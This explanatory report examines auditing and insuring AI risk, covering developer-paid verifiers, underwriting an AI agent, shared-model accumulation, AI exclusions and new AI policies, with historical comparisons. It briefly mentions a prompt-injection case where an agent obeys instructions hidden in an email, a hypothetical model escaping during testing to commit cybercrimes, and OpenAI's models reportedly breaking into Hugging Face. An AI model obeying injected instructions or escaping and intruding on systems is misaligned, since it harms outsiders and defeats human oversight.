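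Liability would let people who relied on a careless audit recover some of their losses. But auditors too can lack the money to pay damages, and firms may refuse the work if one honest mistake could ruin them. Andersen's collapse left only four accounting firms of its size, which made it harder for governments to threaten any of them with closure. Governments would face the same problem in AI if there were only three licensed verifiers.

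The White House accord imposes none of these rules on the companies that signed it. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that officials announced no way of enforcing the accord. According to Stan, the six companies have until 31 January to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place, a month after their deadline for hiring auditors. A company could therefore choose its auditor before deciding what the auditor will measure it against.

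### The case for letting developers pay

Defenders of letting developers pay their auditors can argue that somebody has to fund the new profession. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, points out that the Illinois law describes a profession that nobody yet practises. Developers have the money and need auditors now. A state legislature is unlikely to match what Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend on embedded evaluation. If governments waited until they could pay for every audit, developers might have no auditors in the meantime.

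It is also normal for companies to pay their own auditors. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly. Third-party auditors check food, timber and company accounts under this arrangement. Duflo and colleagues also found some evidence that, even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. Supporters of private verification often cite Underwriters Laboratories. Manufacturers pay it to test their products, and its safety mark appears on billions of them.

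Weil replies that this works because toaster buyers are usually the people a faulty toaster might burn, so they want the test to be strict. Much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who never chose the product, as happened with Hugging Face. The laboratory also built its reputation while it answered to fire insurers, who lost money when it was wrong. Weil would give insurers that role again.

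Licensing is the usual answer to the remaining conflict of interest. Weil repeats the objection that a government expert enough to supervise verifiers would hardly need them. That objection seems too pessimistic for compliance audits. In Gujarat, repeating a fifth of the readings was enough to support a large improvement and took far less work than doing every audit. The objection is more convincing for adequacy assessments, where the government would have to judge the verifier's reasoning. But Gujarat also shows that the threat of losing a licence is weak without re-checks, because its regulator could already decertify dishonest auditors and this had not kept them honest.

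The arguments for having developers pay their auditors are much better than the arguments for letting developers choose them. Developers' fees can build the auditing profession just as well if somebody else picks the auditor. To make this change, the Illinois legislature would only have to let a state agency choose from a list of qualified firms and set the fee in advance. The state wouldn't need to raise any public money, since its law already makes developers buy the audits.

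## How does an insurer price AI risk?

Before insurers can oversee auditors, as Weil proposes, they have to price AI risk. They can complete most of the underwriting process without finding out whether a customer's safety claims are true.

### From questionnaire to renewal

Suppose an online travel agency wants $5 million of liability cover for an AI agent that answers customers' questions and issues refunds. The insurer starts with a questionnaire about which model the agent runs on, what it can do without a person's approval, how many conversations it has and what has gone wrong so far. In its answers, the agency says it tests every update before release. The insurer has only the agency's word for this, though it could later refuse a claim if the answer was false.

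The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025 and found that insurers collected little data on customers' use of AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the think tank CSIS, describes the survey and reports that underwriters at the insurer Beazley now ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover.

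Nobody checks what the agency says about its agent until an outside test or audit, and an insurer can skip that step. Trout points out that testers can attack a live AI system quite cheaply, which nobody could do with a nuclear power plant. But a test measures failures per attempt, and an insurer needs to know the number of claims per year. Suppose the agent withstands 5,000 simulated attacks, roughly the number that ElevenLabs needed for its certificate. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.06 per cent, the top of a 95 per cent confidence range. If people try to trick the agent 100,000 times a year, up to 60 attempts might succeed. The insurer would still have to guess how many of those would lead to a claim, and how much each claim would cost.

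The underwriter then estimates frequency (how often claims will come) and severity (how large they will be). An executive at the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, quoted in The Royal Gazette, asked whether insurers should work this out from lawsuits or "plug into people’s AI systems and stress-test them". Lawsuits concern older systems, but they show what mistakes cost, which testing the current system does not. If the underwriter uses both and estimates a 4 per cent chance of a claim each year, with an average cost of $500,000, the expected loss is $20,000 a year.

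The premium has to be higher than the expected loss of $20,000. Because the 4 per cent figure is partly a guess, the insurer adds 50 per cent for uncertainty, bringing the total to $30,000. If expenses and profit make up 40 per cent of the premium, the agency pays $50,000.

The insurer can set a sublimit, which is a lower cap on one kind of loss within the policy's $5 million limit. CSIS reports that some insurers now do this for AI losses under cyber and professional liability policies. A deductible is the part of each claim that the customer pays. A $50,000 deductible lowers the expected loss to $18,000 and the premium to $45,000, if every claim exceeds the deductible.

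A convincing test could save the agency much more. If the insurer concluded from it that the chance of a claim was 2 per cent and that a 20 per cent addition for uncertainty was enough, the premium would fall from $45,000 to $18,000.

The policy also sets conditions. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's think tank, suggests model audits, outside certification, reporting duties and restrictions on use. The agency might have to keep logs and have a person approve any refund above $1,000. These are further promises, and the insurer can learn whether the agency keeps them only by monitoring the agent or reading the logs after a claim. The start-up Harbor plans to monitor every agent a client runs, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

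The insurer might keep the first $1 million of any loss and pay a reinsurer to take the other $4 million. A reinsurer that covers thousands of policies is unlikely to test one travel agency's AI agent, so it relies on the insurer's checks.

After a year the policy comes up for renewal. The insurer learns very little from a year without claims, because that was 92 per cent likely even if the true risk was twice the estimate. The agency may also have switched to another model. Cyber insurers had a similar problem with yearly questionnaires. Trout reports that they now scan customers' systems continuously and require controls such as multi-factor authentication.

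But an insurer can make money without checking anyone's precautions. Trout notes that cyber insurance is profitable overall, and attributes this to insurers' use of rough indicators such as a company's size and industry. An AI insurer could likewise set the travel agency's premium based on its revenue and number of conversations, without ever finding out whether it tests its updates.

Insurers can price a risk even without a record of past losses. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years. Trout says this was within the right order of magnitude, unlike a government report's estimate of once in 20,000.

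### How generative AI fares on the usual criteria

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association applied them to generative AI and rated each one green, yellow or red. Red means the risk violates the criterion under traditional insurance models.

| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Difficulty with generative AI | Red? |
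|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance, in a pattern it can estimate | Without systematic validation, it is hard to tell whether failures are random | No |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case it can survive | One fault can disrupt many businesses | Yes |
| Average loss | Moderate claims | Fines, lawsuits and lost reputation can be very expensive | Yes |
| Loss frequency | Enough claims to learn from | Little history so far | No |
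| Information asymmetry | A reasonable view of what the customer knows | Insurers struggle to verify systems and safeguards | Yes |
| Adequate premiums | A price that covers costs and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises prices, especially for small firms | No |
| Coverage limits | Limits that customers find useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high ones | No |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Some cover could protect harmful or biased content | No |
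| Legal permissibility | Clear and settled law | Copyright, liability and AI rules are still changing | No |

*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), which summarizes the assessment, singles out the same three criteria. CSIS lists loss frequency among the three failures in one passage and average loss in another; the second list matches the original. The Geneva Association calls its ratings inherently subjective and says that older, narrower kinds of AI do better because their tasks and errors are easier to predict.

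The rating for average loss may partly reflect how broad the category is. To show how widely losses vary, CSIS compares 812 Canadian dollars for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake fraud, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The settlement was about copying books and the fraud was a crime against Arup, though CSIS attributes all three losses to AI confidently generating false content. An insurer would normally price these losses under different policies, and the average for each kind might be more stable than the average for all of them together.

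Information asymmetry is the red rating that auditors could do most to improve. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who buy insurance for businesses, and those whose companies had suffered severe AI failures showed more demand for cover. This is consistent with adverse selection, but a company may also want insurance because a failure has taught it to be careful. An insurer that could examine its applicants' systems could tell the riskier companies from the more careful ones.

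### When every policy depends on one model

Examining customers one at a time does much less to reduce the maximum possible loss. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million loss each year. The expected total is $10 million a year, whatever causes the losses.

If the losses are independent, the actual total will usually be close to $10 million. It has a standard deviation of about $3 million and passes $20 million in fewer than two years out of a thousand. But suppose all 1,000 customers use the same AI model, and only a fault in that model can cause a loss. The insurer then pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other year.

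This changes how much capital the insurer needs. European insurance law requires an insurer to hold enough to survive all but the worst year in 200. The table applies that standard and assumes that investors want a 10 per cent yearly return on the extra capital.

| | Independent losses | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| Loss the insurer must be able to pay | $19 million | $1 billion |
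| Capital needed beyond the expected loss | $9 million | $990 million |
| Yearly cost of that capital, per policy | $900 | $99,000 |
| Premium per policy, before expenses | $10,900 | $109,000 |

Hardly anyone would pay $109,000 a year for $1 million of cover against a 1 per cent risk. The insurer could offer lower limits, exclude failures of shared models, buy reinsurance or leave the market. Reinsurance helps only if the reinsurer's other business does not depend on the same model.

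The insurer could also spread its customers across models. With 200 customers on each of five unrelated models, the chance that at least one model fails rises to nearly 5 per cent, but the loss the insurer must be able to pay falls to $200 million. To do this, the insurer has to know which model each customer uses. A customer may not know which model it uses if it bought software that another company built on someone else's model.

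A capital rule can also fail to cover accumulation. If the rule requires enough capital for the worst year in 200, it would not cover the fault if that had a 1 in 250 chance of happening in a given year. An insurer that held only the required capital might set aside nothing for the fault, then go bankrupt when it happened.

Real portfolios lie somewhere between the two columns, since a fault in a shared model would harm some customers but not others. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, says insurers cannot afford a single mistake by an AI provider that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". A similar failure occurred with ordinary software in 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Trout puts the cost in the tens of billions of dollars.

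A thousand careful companies can run the same faulty model, so auditing them would not prevent this kind of loss, but auditing the model's developer might. Insurers therefore have a financial interest in audits of frontier developers, even if they never insure one.

### What ordinary policies now leave out

Most existing business policies do not mention AI. If a chatbot leaves peanuts out of the allergy information it writes for a restaurant and a customer falls ill, an ordinary general liability policy would probably cover the injury, because coverage does not depend on who wrote the information. Insurers call this "silent" AI cover, and they collected no premium for it. More than 60 per cent of the medium-sized and large firms in the Geneva Association's survey believed that their existing policies covered generative AI, and many may have been right at the time.

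Insurers have begun to remove this cover. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy forms for American insurers. It is unrelated to the standards body behind ISO/IEC 42001. Its exclusion for general liability policies, which took effect on 1 January 2026, removes cover for losses "arising out of" generative AI. Insurers can choose whether to use it. The insurer W.R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, the restaurant could lose its cover if the customer alleged that a chatbot wrote the menu, even if a waiter had written it.

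American insurers often need a state regulator's approval for such changes. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers all asked for approval, and that regulators granted more than 80 per cent of the requests, with the most approvals in Florida, Connecticut and Maryland. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026.

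Insurers don't have to use an exclusion once it is approved. AIG obtained approval for one and said it had no current plans to use it. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August. That is few for a country with millions of businesses, but the standard form was less than eight months old. The article also found no replacement product from "admitted" insurers, which state regulators license and whose policy terms they oversee.

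More exclusions are on the way. The Insurance Services Office confirmed in July that it was drafting some for AI agents. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). The law firm Fenwick says in *The End of 'Silent AI'?* that insurers are also narrowing cyber, professional, directors' and employment policies separately, so a company could own all four and find that none covers a particular AI loss.

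### What the new AI policies cover

Some insurers sell explicit AI cover instead. The oldest of the products below, Munich Re's aiSure, dates from 2018.

| Seller | What it covers | Limit or main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | An AI system that misses an agreed accuracy or error rate | Experts examine the system, and its error rate helps set the price |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false outputs and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million per customer |
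| AIUC | Losses from AI agents | Up to $50 million per customer; AIUC-1 certification can qualify an agent |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI at medium-sized and large companies | The claim must arrive during the policy period |
| CFC | AI losses, written explicitly into seven existing kinds of policy | Part of a broader policy |

Munich Re's AiSure comes closest to testing a customer's claim directly. Suppose a bank and Munich Re agree that a mortgage-screening tool should make errors in no more than 2 per cent of cases. If the rate reaches 5 per cent and the bank loses money, one version of the policy pays without anyone having to sue. Munich Re therefore has a reason to measure the error rate carefully before it signs. This works for tasks with a right answer that someone can check soon afterwards, but not for rare catastrophes.

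Armilla sells and manages policies backed by two insurers in the Lloyd's market, Chaucer and Axis Capital. As at AIUC, the company that assesses the customer does not bear most of the loss.

Insurers are still adding AI products. CFC announced AI cover within its intellectual property policy in September 2026, after a similar move by Beazley (McGee, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*, 2026). In November, Cowbell announced a separate policy for smaller American businesses that use AI agents (Insurance Journal, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, 2026). Some policies are narrower than their names suggest. AXA XL's generative AI cover, for example, mainly protects companies that develop and run their own models, and may not help a company that only uses ChatGPT.

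*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance items: 14 AI products and endorsements, six older kinds of policy and six sets of exclusions. Its sources include product descriptions from insurers such as HSB, a Munich Re company. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people judged whether the item covered the threat, excluded it, was unclear about it or did not address it.

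Insurers are specialising in particular failures. Munich Re focuses on models whose accuracy declines over time, Armilla on false outputs, and Coalition, a cyber insurer, on deepfakes. Older policies leave coverage unclear in many cases. For instance, a cyber policy might cover "unauthorized access" to a computer system. If an attacker hides instructions in an email and a company's own AI agent follows them, a court might have to decide whether that counts as unauthorised access, since the agent was allowed to use the system.

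Leung and colleagues place three threats outside conventional private insurance. The first is an agent that can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can send messages out, which together let attackers steal data. They think a company should fix that design before it seeks insurance. The second is lying about what a product's AI can do, a form of deliberate wrongdoing, which insurers have long refused to cover. Leung and colleagues consider only the third, a failure in a model that many companies share, to be a new problem for insurers.

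The study measures what insurers advertise. If a product page mentioned false outputs, the coders counted them as covered without seeing the contract, so Leung and colleagues treat their count of covered threats as an upper bound. Many of the 55 threats also overlap. A company could use the results to decide which insurers to call, but it would still have to read the policy.

### Models that insurers cannot examine

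Restricted access to models is another worry, which Gallagher Re raised in June 2026 after Anthropic released its Mythos model only to vetted partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Anthropic's Fourth Way* (Pocock, 2026) asks what reinsurers should do when developers keep their most capable models from the people who evaluate them. Gallagher Re answered that insurers would end up pricing uncertainty instead of risk, which "almost always leads to higher premiums, narrower coverage or both" (*Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*, Risk & Insurance, 2026). For the travel agency, increasing the addition for uncertainty from 20 to 100 per cent would raise the premium from $18,000 to $30,000, with no change in the estimated risk.

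This argument is stronger for some kinds of insurance than others. The travel agency's insurer mainly needs to test the agency's own AI agent, which the agency can allow. Restricted models are a bigger problem for anyone who insures Anthropic and for cyber insurers, which have to guess what attackers will soon be able to do. Gallagher Re cited data showing that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. An insurer's price could therefore become badly wrong within months.

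Public benchmarks do not fill the gap. Leading models' scores are now too close together for an insurer to distinguish one customer's risk from another's, and Gallagher Re noted that a model with a high score can still make inconsistent decisions that lead to lawsuits. Benchmarks also do not show whether failures would hit many customers at once, and the accumulation example suggests that not knowing this costs an insurer the most.

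Testers could measure part of this risk by checking how often different models fail on the same tasks. Suppose they give two models the same 10,000 tasks and each model fails 100. If the failures are unrelated, both models should fail on about one task. If both fail on the same 80, an insurer gains little by spreading its customers between them. Such testing need not cost much. Running one broad set of benchmarks on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000, according to Gallagher Re. However, a test of shared failures would need tasks that resemble customers' real work.

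### Insurance for the developers themselves

Frontier developers have far less cover than they might need. According to CSIS, the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon. That was less than a third of the $1 billion in property damage at which state laws begin to treat an incident as catastrophic, though OpenAI's cover may have changed since then. Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds, and had reportedly considered using investors' money for future settlements. Kalinich said insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover the companies that provide AI models.

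There are also too few frontier developers for ordinary pooling to work. An insurer can predict its yearly losses fairly well with 1,000 similar and independent customers, but not with six developers, and a single claim could exceed all the premiums the six have ever paid.

Developers limit some of their exposure by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A company that paid $60,000 in that period and lost $3 million because of a model's mistake could recover at most $60,000. The rest of the loss falls on the customer, whose own insurer may be adding an AI exclusion. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft make an exception to these limits for intellectual property claims against their customers. Such a cap would not limit what Hugging Face could claim, since it had no contract with OpenAI.

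OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company. Google and Microsoft already use captives for some risks. A developer that puts $500 million into a captive is setting aside its own money for claims. If the captive underestimates the danger, no outsider loses money unless the captive has bought reinsurance. A reinsurer would have its own money at stake, and so a reason to ask for the developer's test logs.

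## Do insurers make the companies they cover safer?

A reinsurer that reads a developer's test logs can price the risk more accurately, but the developer becomes safer only if it changes something as a result. Insurers can bring about such changes in several ways, but each costs money or drives away customers, so an insurer uses them only where it expects to save more than it loses.

### How insurers reduce losses

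| Method | How it works | What it costs the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing by risk | Careful customers pay less, so a precaution can pay for itself | Collecting and checking evidence about each customer |
| Conditions of cover | The customer must take a precaution or risk losing its cover | Disputes over claims, and sales lost to rivals that demand less |
| Inspection | An expert finds a fault before it causes a loss | Salaries and travel, year after year |
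| Advice | The customer learns which precautions are worth buying | Specialist staff, and possible lawsuits if the advice is bad |
| Research | The insurer discovers new precautions | A large bill in advance, for results that rivals can use |
| Standard-setting | Builders, manufacturers and governments adopt what insurers have learned | Staff time, and agreement among competitors |
| Refusal | A company that needs insurance must improve or stop | The lost premium, and any influence over a company that carries on uninsured |

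The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue describe these methods in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) and in a shorter version for the Cato Institute. They think prices have an advantage over government rules. A regulator usually has to decide whether everyone must install a safety device, while an insurer can offer a discount and let each customer decide whether the device is worth the cost. For example, American car insurers have often taken 20 per cent off the premium for a hidden transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. The transmitters also deter thieves from taking other people's cars, a benefit that an insurer covering many drivers has reason to pay for but a single driver does not.

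Checking customers' answers is expensive, so insurers often accept the application form and investigate only the customers who later make a claim. If 4 per cent of customers claim each year, the insurer has to check only those customers' applications. A customer that lied about something important can lose its cover, which gives customers a reason to tell the truth. But this check comes after the harm, and it doesn't help when a customer honestly believes in a safeguard that doesn't work. After a catastrophe, cancelling the policy could leave victims with only the company's own assets to claim against.

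### When prevention outweighs moral hazard

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) weighs moral hazard against the insurer's efforts to prevent losses. Those efforts can outweigh moral hazard only where companies were already taking too little care.

Trout expects companies to take too little care mainly in preventing large, rare accidents that hurt outsiders. Customers can stop buying a product they fear is dangerous, but outsiders have no such power. One of Trout's examples is an AI model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face about seven months after the paper appeared.

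How much an insurer does to reduce risk depends partly on the customer's size. One large company is cheaper to inspect than thousands of small ones with the same total cover, and it keeps better records. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

Insurers' effect on safety also depends on the size and frequency of losses. An insurer can sell small policies against a new risk, wait for claims and adjust its prices. It can't do this with a catastrophe that might bankrupt it, so it has to study the risk in advance or stay out of the market. Trout cites research on pollution insurance that fits this account. Cover for small, frequent pollution seems to have made some companies less careful, or at best slightly more careful, while cover for catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from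 storage tanks, seems to have reduced harm.

Insurers' usual methods don't work for some risks. Workers breathed asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, but the most expensive lawsuits came decades later, too late for a higher premium to change the employer's behaviour. Ransomware insurance may encourage attackers, who can expect an insured victim to pay. And wherever liability depends on proving fault, an insurer may find it cheaper to help a customer hide evidence of carelessness than to make the customer more careful. Trout therefore thinks insurers prevent more harm when the law makes liability clear and does not require victims to prove fault.

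The type of insurer also matters. Most of the success stories Trout found involve mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers. These customers pay for one another's accidents, so they have a reason to watch one another.

Trout concludes that insurers could considerably reduce harm from frontier AI but probably won't by default. They could help because developers are racing for market share and none could pay for a large enough catastrophe. Without intervention, however, insurers would exclude the worst risks, and the richest developers would insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own. Trout wants one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, to cover the few leading developers against named catastrophes, and expects this to happen only if the law requires developers to buy insurance.

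### Steam boilers

The insurers of steam boilers spent an unusually large share of their income on prevention. After a disastrous explosion in 1854, an association in Manchester began inspecting boilers without insuring them. Another British company added an insurance policy in 1859, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the combination to the United States in 1866. Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, written fifty years later, reports that inspections took about half of all premium income. From 1906 to 1915, inspectors found 1,685,920 defects, about 184,000 of them dangerous. Hartford's standards also became the usual specifications for building and maintaining boilers, according to Munich Re's *The history of HSB*. (Munich Re owns the company.)

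Some of those dangerous defects would surely have caused explosions. Fitch says that inspection reduces losses but does not compare insured boilers with similar uninsured ones, and national totals can't replace that comparison. During the 1850s, about 90 boilers exploded each year, according to Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*. In 1880, after Hartford had been in business for 14 years, 170 explosions killed 259 people, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. American industry had grown so much in between that these figures reveal little about how dangerous each boiler was.

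Most locomotive boilers were uninsured, and locomotives had a very poor accident record. Fitch reports that explosions became noticeably less common after a federal commission took control of how railways designed, built and inspected these boilers. The data cover only a year or two, but they suggest that inspection could work without insurance. Insurers contributed a way to pay for inspection, decades before the federal government acted on locomotives.

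### Research that rivals can copy

An inspection mainly benefits the insurer that pays for it, but research also benefits the insurer's rivals. Suppose five insurers have equal shares of a market, and a $10 million study would find a safeguard that saves each of them $4 million in claims. An insurer that paid for the study alone would lose $6 million, while each of its rivals would gain $4 million and could use the savings to cut prices and take its customers. No insurer would pay for the study alone, although each would gain $2 million if all five split the bill.

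An insurer with the whole market would also pay for the study, because it would keep the full $20 million. Trout cites evidence from Swiss housing insurance that monopoly insurers spend more on preventing losses. But a monopoly can have the opposite incentive where victims must prove negligence. Courts often judge a company against common practice in its industry, so a study that raised that standard could expose the insurer's other customers to lawsuits.

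Competing insurers can share the cost of finding out what is safe. Underwriters Laboratories, for example, could test an electrical design for all of them. Ben-Shahar and Logue note that builders, firefighters, courts and lawmakers came to accept many of the insurance industry's fire standards as the state of the art. The standards clearly influenced practice, but it is much harder to establish how many fires they prevented, because wiring, building laws and fire brigades improved over the same period.

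American car insurers did something similar by funding the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a non-profit that crashes new cars and publishes ratings of how well they protect people. Ben-Shahar and Logue say its ratings are often stricter than the government's and cover more kinds of danger. Car buyers use the ratings, so manufacturers have a reason to improve their designs. Insurers also lobbied the government to require airbags. Trout says this work contributed to a 90 per cent fall in deaths per mile driven during the twentieth century, though better roads and emergency medicine must have contributed too.

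The evidence on monitoring individual drivers is more direct. In one American study that Trout cites, drivers let insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than others, and became 30 per cent safer still under monitoring. But another study that Trout cites found strong evidence that having insurance made drivers less careful. The two findings are compatible, because car insurance can cause some crashes while insurers' monitoring and research prevent others. Neither study measures the net effect.

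### Nuclear inspections

Nuclear power comes closest to the arrangement that Trout wants for AI. After a 1957 law required nuclear plants to carry insurance, insurance companies formed a pool called American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on part of that compulsory cover. It employs nuclear engineers and regularly inspects the plants. The results go into an "Engineering Rating Factor", which can add a surcharge to a plant's premium.

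The factor matches fairly well with reports by the government's nuclear regulator and with a safety index that the industry's oversight body usually keeps private. This suggests that the insurers can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones, which the boiler records cannot show, but it does not prove that the surcharge makes any plant safer. Serious safety incidents at American plants have fallen by more than 90 per cent, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit. But government inspectors and the industry body were examining the same plants, so their effects are hard to separate from the insurers'.

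The pool has gradually kept more of the risk and passed less to reinsurers, which suggests growing confidence in its own judgement. But its maximum coverage, adjusted for inflation, has hardly grown since 1957.

### Cyber insurance

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked, and then reward companies for adopting them. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that the market grew but did little to improve security.

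The questionnaire was part of the problem, because a company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if it had forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. An insurer that cannot detect such gaps has little basis for a discount, so most based premiums on revenue and industry instead. Suppose two shops with the same revenue each pay $100,000 a year, and one spends $300,000 on better security. If both still pay $100,000 the following year, the pricing favors the shop that spent nothing.

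Insurers could have done better assessments, but customers and their brokers disliked intrusive ones, and an insurer that insisted on one could lose business to a rival with a shorter form. Schwarcz and Wolff add in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that insurers did not always learn from claims. The lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had failed, because a victim might use the record against the customer in court. This reduced the customer's liability but made the next attack harder to prevent.

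Ransomware claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff take this as evidence that insurers did not understand the risk. Trout blames the worst of the losses on the pandemic, when companies hurriedly moved their staff to remote work, and notes that prices later recovered. Trout also notes that American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 per cent of their premiums in 2017, less than in previous years, even though the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion that year.

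These figures don't show that insurers charged careful companies less, and Trout accepts this. The newer practice of scanning customers' systems may work better. To find out, researchers would need to compare attacks on scanned customers with attacks on similar unscanned companies. Schwarcz and Wolff say many insurers still rely on questionnaires because they don't want to upset clients.

### The dispute over private regulation

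Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that private insurers can, and sometimes do, regulate safety better than government. Unlike a government agency, an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk. Insurers can also turn a vague legal duty to take "due care" into specific instructions, such as to install a sprinkler.

Workers' compensation provides some of the best evidence that insurers can make companies safer. American states made employers pay for injuries at work without proof of fault, and required them to insure. Insurers then charged more to employers whose workers had more accidents. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite direct evidence that this pricing improved safety, especially at larger firms. Trout adds that injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945 as insurers' engineers worked to prevent accidents, though machines also improved over the same period. Employers could not reduce these claims much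 by disputing fault, so their money was better spent on preventing injuries than on lawyers.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that most of what people call regulation by insurance only limits the damage that insurance does. Suppose a group of uninsured companies would have ten accidents a year. With full insurance and no controls, they become careless and have 15. The insurer then introduces deductibles and inspections, and accidents fall to 12. The controls prevented three accidents, but the companies still have two more than they would without insurance. A study that compares only the insurer's records from before and after the controls would not show this increase.

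Abraham and Schwarcz also note the problem that insurers can copy their rivals' work. Other research shows insurers focusing on lawsuits rather than the harm that leads to them. One study that Trout cites found that insurers who cover discrimination claims mostly taught employers how to avoid being sued. Another found that insurers of company directors often did little to limit corporate wrongdoing.

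Both sides accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm, but they disagree about how often. Trout reports that even the sceptics think specialised insurers can be effective, which fits the boiler and nuclear cases. The optimists have shown that insurers can prevent accidents, but the sceptics are right that few of the cases make the key comparison between insured companies and similar uninsured ones.

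### A travel agency and a frontier laboratory

The travel agency whose AI agent issues refunds is a small customer with a fairly ordinary risk. Most mistakes would hurt its own customers, who can complain or book elsewhere, so it already has some reason to be careful. If its insurer spent half the premium on inspection, as boiler insurers did, a $45,000 premium would pay for $22,500 of checking. Brundage and colleagues price even the lightest audit they describe at $300,000 or more. But $22,500 could pay for automated attacks that test the agent, and the insurer could reuse them on thousands of similar businesses.

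Standard conditions of cover would probably help the agency most. A rule that a person must approve every refund above $1,000 costs the insurer almost nothing to write, and the insurer would soon learn from claims whether the limit was too high. But a rival insurer might offer the same cover without the rule. The agency also does not control the model its agent runs on, so an insurer could make the agency use the model more carefully but not make the model itself safer.

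A laboratory training a frontier model has more of the features that Trout associates with a large benefit from insurance. An accident could hurt millions of outsiders, there are only a few such laboratories to inspect, and no insurer could risk waiting for claims. The inspection budget would also be larger. Insurers told Trout that a policy of a few hundred million dollars for catastrophic risks might cost 6 to 10 per cent of its limit each year. At 8 per cent, $300 million of cover would cost $24 million a year. Much of that would have to compensate investors for risking their capital, but a tenth of the premium would be $2.4 million, enough for an audit at Brundage and colleagues' second level.

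The obstacles are also greater. An AI laboratory can train a model without insurance, so an insurer could not stop it by refusing cover. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could price risks such as AI help with a biological attack, since there is no useful record of past cases and little agreement about which safeguards work. They are more hopeful about insurance for self-driving cars, whose crashes are frequent and hard to hide. Trout concedes that nearly all the relevant expertise is inside the AI companies, but argues that a government agency would have the same problem.

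Trout also argues that a crude premium is better than none. If the premium rose with the size of a laboratory's operations, the laboratory would have a reason to cut back on risky work, even if the insurer could not judge how carefully it worked. This is true, but such a premium would not have corrected OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let its evaluation continue after an alert. To do that, an insurer would have needed the right to ask beforehand who could stop a test, and engineers able to judge whether the models could escape.

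## Should AI developers be required to carry insurance?

An insurer can question a developer about its tests only if the developer wants a policy, and frontier developers are free to go without one. In a July 2026 essay, Weil criticises developers for choosing their own verifiers and proposes to make liability insurance compulsory and have insurers do the verification.

### Weil's argument

Weil expects competition to make verifiers lenient and insurers accurate, because they face different consequences for their mistakes. A verifier that passes a dangerous model may lose its reputation or its licence, but it pays none of the damages. An insurer that underestimates the danger has to pay claims, and one that overestimates it loses the customer to a cheaper rival.

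The insurer has money at risk for as long as the policy runs, so it has a reason to keep monitoring the developer. It can also require safety fixes as a condition of further cover. It could hire the specialists who would otherwise work for a verifier, and it could pay an independent firm to evaluate the developer. That firm would answer to a client that loses money if the evaluation is wrong.

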